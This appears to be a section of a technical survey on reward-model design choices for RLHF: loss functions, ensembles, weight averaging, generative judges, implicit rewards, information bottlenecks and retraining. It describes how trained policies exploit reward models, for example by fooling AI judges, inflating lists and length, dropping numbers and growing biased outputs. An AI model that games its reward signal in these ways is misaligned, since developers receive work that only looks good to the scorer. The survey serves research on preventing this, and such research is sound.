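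## Design choices: data, objective, ensembles and judges

Monitoring reveals reward hacking only after it has begun. Developers can also try to make the reward model harder to exploit through their choice of training loss, the number of models they combine, the form of the judgement and how often they retrain. Many papers on these choices measure ranking accuracy without training a policy, so the effect on policy updates is often still uncertain.

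### What the objective makes of ties and gaps

Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a wide score gap means labellers agreed, even if the difference between the responses is small. If almost everyone prefers a clean answer to the same answer with a typo, the reward model learns a wide gap for a trivial fault, and the policy gradient gives the fault a correspondingly large weight. The loss also does not model ties. Developers can drop tied pairs, which leaves the gap between equally good responses unconstrained, or label half of them each way, which pulls the gap towards zero.

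In regression on ratings, people rate each response on its own, say from 1 to 5, and training minimises the squared difference between score and rating. Two responses with the same rating have the same target score, a response rated one point higher has a target one point higher, and the zero point is no longer arbitrary. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, this loss has zero gradient once the score matches the rating. Its main weakness is that people use the rating scale differently, so one person may give a 3 to a response that another would give a 4. Ji and colleagues trained their proof judge, described earlier, partly with a loss of this kind, but they didn't use the judge to train a policy.

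Graded comparisons are a compromise. Labellers still compare two responses, but they also say whether the better one is slightly, clearly or much better. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe three common ways to fit such labels into the Bradley-Terry loss. If s is the score of the preferred response minus that of the other, the losses are

margin: −log σ(s − m)

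scaled: −m · log σ(s)

soft label: −p · log σ(s) − (1 − p) · log σ(−s)

In the margin version, m might be 3 for "significantly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". At a gap of 3, the gradient widening the gap still has size 0.5 for a pair with m = 3, but only 0.05 for a pair with m = 0, so strong preferences end up further apart. The scaled version counts one strong preference as several weak ones but sets no target for the gap. The soft label sets a target of ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.9 for p = 0.95 and 0.6 for p = 0.65. In all three, developers have to pick m or p by hand.

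Afsharrad and colleagues learn the equivalent numbers from the data. Their datasets use seven labels, from −3 for "significantly worse" to +3 for "significantly better", so they place six thresholds on the line of possible score gaps, and each label corresponds to one interval. With symmetric thresholds, the probability of the middle label, a tie, is

P(tie) = σ(ζ₁ − s) − σ(−ζ₁ − s)

where ζ₁ is the smallest positive threshold. The other labels have the same form with their own thresholds. A tie pulls the gap towards zero, and "slightly better" pulls it towards the middle of its interval. Only the two extreme labels, whose intervals have no outer limit, keep pushing responses apart. The width of the tie band determines how much difference the loss tolerates between equals. On a gap of 1, a tie label has a pull of 0.38 if ζ₁ is 1 and 0.10 if ζ₁ is 3.

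Equally good responses still get similar, not identical, scores, and GRPO can amplify the remaining differences when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. But ζ₁ estimates how large a gap has to be before people notice it, which could help developers set the tolerance for reward clustering.

The version with symmetric thresholds had the highest average accuracy in 7 of 12 comparisons across three language models, two datasets and two benchmarks. In the other five, one of the hand-tuned losses did better. On RewardBench, a Llama-based reward model made 433 errors with plain Bradley-Terry and 282 with the ordinal loss, and the average gap on wrongly ordered pairs fell from 3.83 to 0.50. Large errors distort the update most, so the smaller gap could matter more than the gain in accuracy.

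Part of the fall may only reflect a smaller score scale. If a model already orders all its training examples correctly, multiplying its scores and thresholds by the same factor lowers the loss further, so Afsharrad and colleagues penalise large thresholds. The penalty probably also keeps the scores small, which shrinks the gaps on wrong pairs. GRPO would cancel any difference in scale. The team didn't train any policies, so it remains open whether an ordinal loss improves the gradient.

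### Three models and one bad answer

A reward model's accuracy on test data is a poor guide to how it will score the unusual texts that training produces. For *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained 25 reward models of each size on the same data, varying only the random seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning. On summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time.

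If reward models make different errors, combining their scores should cancel some of the errors. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance between models. Suppose three reward models each score three answers to a question about getting red wine out of a wool jumper. The scores are invented, and λ is 0.5.

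| Answer | True reward | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blot it and rinse with cold water | 1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Scrub it in boiling water | −1 | 4.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | −1.25 |
| A long list of general laundry tips | 0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.00 |

Model 1 scores the boiling-water answer far too high, so training on Model 1 alone would make that answer more likely. Taking the mean reduces the error but still leaves the boiling-water answer level with the good one. Taking the lowest score or applying the variance penalty puts it well below. If these answers form a group, the good answer's advantage over the group mean is −0.33 under the mean, +0.13 under the lowest score and +0.41 under the variance penalty.

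None of the rules helps with the list. All three models overrate it by about 2 points, so there is no disagreement to penalise, and it gets the largest advantage every time. A formula for the mean shows the limit. If each model's error has variance v and the errors of any two models have a correlation of c, the error of the average of K models has variance

v · (c + (1 − c)/K)

With a correlation of 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 0.6v, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.5v. Conservative rules also have the drawback that if only one model gives an excellent answer a high score, they treat that score just like Model 1's mistake.

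The arbitrary constant in Bradley-Terry scores causes another problem. Suppose Model 2 scores every answer to this prompt 10 points lower. The baseline removes the effect on the mean, but Model 2 always has the lowest score, so the other two models no longer affect the minimum. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. The variance penalty also depends on scale, since multiplying all scores by 10 multiplies the mean by 10 and the variance by 100.

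### Ensembles on trained policies

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy. Five small reward models, which differed only in their random seeds, provided the proxy reward. The team also ran a version with 25% of the labels flipped to imitate human disagreement.

With best-of-n sampling, neither conservative rule led to over-optimisation, even with 12,500 responses per prompt, but optimising the mean did when the labels were noisy. Under PPO, the conservative rules reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it also required a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model required a weight of 0.2, which greatly reduced the gold reward. With noisy labels, disagreement between the five models grew about 2.5-fold when PPO optimised the mean, but only about 20% with a variance penalty. The policy trained on the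 mean had evidently moved towards responses that some of the models scored too highly.

Results with human labels are less encouraging. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks and compared ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning with ensembles whose members also differed in pretraining. When they used the largest reward models to select summaries by best-of-n sampling, the win rate over the starting policy was 85.3% for a single model, 87.3% for five models with shared pretraining and 90% for five with separate pretraining. Separate pretraining also gave the best results under PPO, but evaluation with a judge that was not trained on the same preference data showed more reward hacking than the team's own evaluation model did.

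The errors that remained were those shared by every reward model in the ensemble. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the helpfulness data were lists, but after a language model was trained with an ensemble, roughly 50% of its answers were. Summaries doubled in length, and models trained to write factually accurate summaries left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from their training data.

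The two papers probably disagree because the reward model errors they examine come from different sources. Flipped labels and random seeds affect each model differently, so an ensemble can detect those errors, but a pattern in human labels affects every model trained on them.

Ensembles also use a lot of memory, because several reward models must stay loaded during training (*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, 2024). *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this by giving the models one shared network with a separate final layer each, and uses the lowest of their scores. But models that share more parameters are likely to share more errors. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles with separate low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to a common network,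 resisted reward hacking better than ensembles with only separate final layers.

Weight-averaged reward models (WARM), a method from 2024, average the parameters of several reward models to make one, which takes only as much compute to run as a single model. If the original models' parameters are close together, the combined model's score is roughly the mean of their scores. However, the models must start from the same pretrained network, which rules out the separate pretraining that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests. The single score also doesn't show how much the models disagree, so it can't support a conservative rule that relies on disagreement.

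By 2025, ensembles had become a baseline for newer methods. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) and *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) both compared their methods against ensembles, and the second also included WARM. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) found that PPO made biased responses more common with WARM and with two other methods meant to prevent reward hacking, and that they increased fastest with WARM.

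### Scalar heads and written judgements

Most of these experiments used a scalar head, the usual final layer that outputs one number. It scores a response in a single pass through the network, without generating text. A generative judge writes its verdict, often after a critique, and can rate one response or compare two.

A rating has only a few levels unless the developer averages over the probabilities of the rating tokens (see the section on discrete scores). Comparisons are coarser still. Judges can also favour a response because of its position in the prompt. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a language model to evaluate their policies, they ran every pair in both orders and sampled eight verdicts for each order. Doing the same during training would take 448 verdicts for a group of eight responses, which contains 28 pairs, or 128 if the judge compared each response only with a fixed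 reference answer.

Comparisons within a group also discard the size of differences. Suppose a response's reward is the share of the other seven responses that it beats. The average reward is then always 0.5, and a response that is barely better than the rest gets 1, the same as one that is far better. This resembles GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which also exaggerates small differences when the responses are nearly equal. Allowing the judge to declare ties helps if it does so reliably.

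Written judgements do not prevent reward hacking. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that an AI judge passes its blind spots on to the policy, which can learn to produce what the judge favours. Policies learned to fool the judges in the experiments by Ackermann and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, described earlier.

Zhang and colleagues also compared a judge with a scalar reward model on a trained policy, a rare comparison. The judge did better, but its reward was also bounded, so the form of the judgement may not have been the cause.

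### The reward implied by a policy

A policy trained directly on preference pairs, as in direct preference optimisation, can itself score responses. Solving the formula for the optimal policy for the reward gives, up to a constant for each prompt,

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

A response has a high implicit reward if training has made it more likely. Computing this reward takes one pass through the trained policy and one through the starting policy. The logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is a sum over tokens, so the same two passes also give each token's share of the reward.

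*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared implicit rewards with scalar heads, using the same data, loss and starting models (six, with 1 to 8 billion parameters). The table shows the ranking accuracy of both.

| Training data | Test responses | Scalar head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
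| General chat | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward did worse when the task stayed the same but the wording changed. To see why, suppose both models learn that "Yes" is better than "No" as an answer to some prompt, and that training changes only their final layers. The scalar head learns a direction in the space of internal representations, so it also gives "Sure" a higher score if the two words have similar representations. The implicit reward model instead raises the probability of the token "Yes". This doesn't change the relative probabilities of "Sure" and "Nope", so the model learns nothing about which of those two is better. Razin and colleagues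 prove this for one-token responses.

With longer responses, implicit reward models can do worse than guessing, because making one wording more likely can make a paraphrase less likely. In a test with statements to agree or disagree with, scalar heads and implicit rewards both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the scalar heads were still 100% accurate, but the implicit rewards were only about 2% accurate.

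An implicit reward model can recognise good answers without being able to write them, so the need to learn both tasks probably doesn't explain the gap. The team tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward recognised 99.3% of them, slightly more than the scalar head, although the policy could not produce a single one. This is possible because, with β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 1 only requires the right answer to become about 22,000 times as likely relative to a wrong one. An answer that starts with a probability of one in a trillion would still almost never appear.

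Scalar heads also produced wider score gaps than implicit rewards, relative to the overall spread of scores (1.01 against 0.81 on ordinary chat responses). Razin and colleagues consider this an advantage for reinforcement learning, in line with the theorems on reward variance, but they didn't train policies on either kind of reward. A policy trained on an implicit reward would probably hack it by repeating favoured phrases, though this is untested. The findings don't extend to every reward computed from a language model's token probabilities. When the model judged a response by answering "Yes" or "No", with the probability of "Yes" as the reward, it generalised much like a scalar head.

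### Forgetting irrelevant features

If reward models learn superficial cues, one remedy is to limit how much they can retain about each response. *InfoRM* (2024) does this with an information bottleneck. The network first compresses the response into a short, noisy code and then computes the score from the code alone. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) gives the quantity to maximise as

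log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) − w · (information cost of both codes)

The information term is the KL divergence between the distribution of the code and a fixed reference distribution, and w is its weight. Suppose recording whether a response contains a list adds 0.5 nats to this term for each response with a list. If w is 0.1, recording it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the preference loss by more than 0.05 for each such response.

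The bottleneck therefore removes features that do little to predict people's choices. If the labels are biased, the code retains that bias because it helps to predict them. This may be why biased responses also became more common under PPO with InfoRM, though more slowly than with WARM. *InfoRM* also uses the codes to detect over-optimisation during training.

### Retraining on fresh responses

Retraining the reward model means collecting responses from the current policy, asking people to compare them in pairs, and fitting the model again. Razin and colleagues tested different data mixes and showed how much such pairs can increase reward variance and accuracy.

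Fresh pairs also contain more evidence about the habits that the policy is exploiting. If 8% of responses are lists, as in the helpfulness data, about 15% of random pairs compare a list with something else. If 50% are lists, half of the pairs do. The new labels can then correct a reward model that overrates lists, as long as people don't overrate them too. If they do, retraining confirms the error. Wang and colleagues warn that policies and their evaluators often develop the same blind spots as they adapt to each other.

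*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining on AlpacaFarm. Over-optimisation tended to decrease with each round as the reward models came closer to the ground truth, but performance gains also shrank. The shrinking gains fit the calculation from Gao and colleagues' formula, in which the benefit of k rounds grows only with log k.

The choice of starting policy for the next round also matters. Restarting from the original policy was robust but limited how far optimisation could go. Other starting points often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, perhaps because a policy that writes mostly hacks rarely samples a good response for the new reward model to reinforce. Retraining can also change the scores' zero point and scale, so developers have to recheck the KL weight and any clipping limits or reference scores.

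| Choice | Property of the signal it affects | Best evidence | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on ratings | Zero point and size of gaps; equal ratings share a target | More accurate proof judging, but no trained policy | People use rating scales differently |
| Ordinal labels with learned thresholds | Size of gaps and treatment of ties | Fewer and smaller ranking errors in Afsharrad and colleagues' tests; no trained policy | Graded labels and a penalty on the thresholds |
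| Mean of several models | Errors that differ between models | Best-of-n win rate of 90% against 85.3% for one model, from Eisenstein and colleagues | Several models in memory; large single errors get through |
| Lowest score or variance penalty | Errors on which models disagree | No over-optimisation under PPO with a small KL penalty, from Coste and colleagues | Several models in memory; underrates good responses that few models recognise |
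| Weight averaging | Roughly the same errors as the mean | Bias still grew under PPO in *Alignment Tampering* | Training several models; no measure of disagreement |
| Generative judge | Granularity and the kind of error | Hacking began later than with a scalar model in Zhang and colleagues' tests, which also changed the bounds | Generated text, and many verdicts for pairs |
| Implicit reward | Sensitivity to wording | Accuracy of 60.2% against 66.5% on reworded responses, from Razin and colleagues; no trained policy | Two passes per response |
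| Information bottleneck | Sensitivity to irrelevant features | Bias grew more slowly than with weight averaging in *Alignment Tampering* | Another weight to tune; biases in the labels survive |
| Retraining on fresh responses | Errors on responses that were rare at first | Over-optimisation tended to fall over rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* | New labels each round, with diminishing gains |
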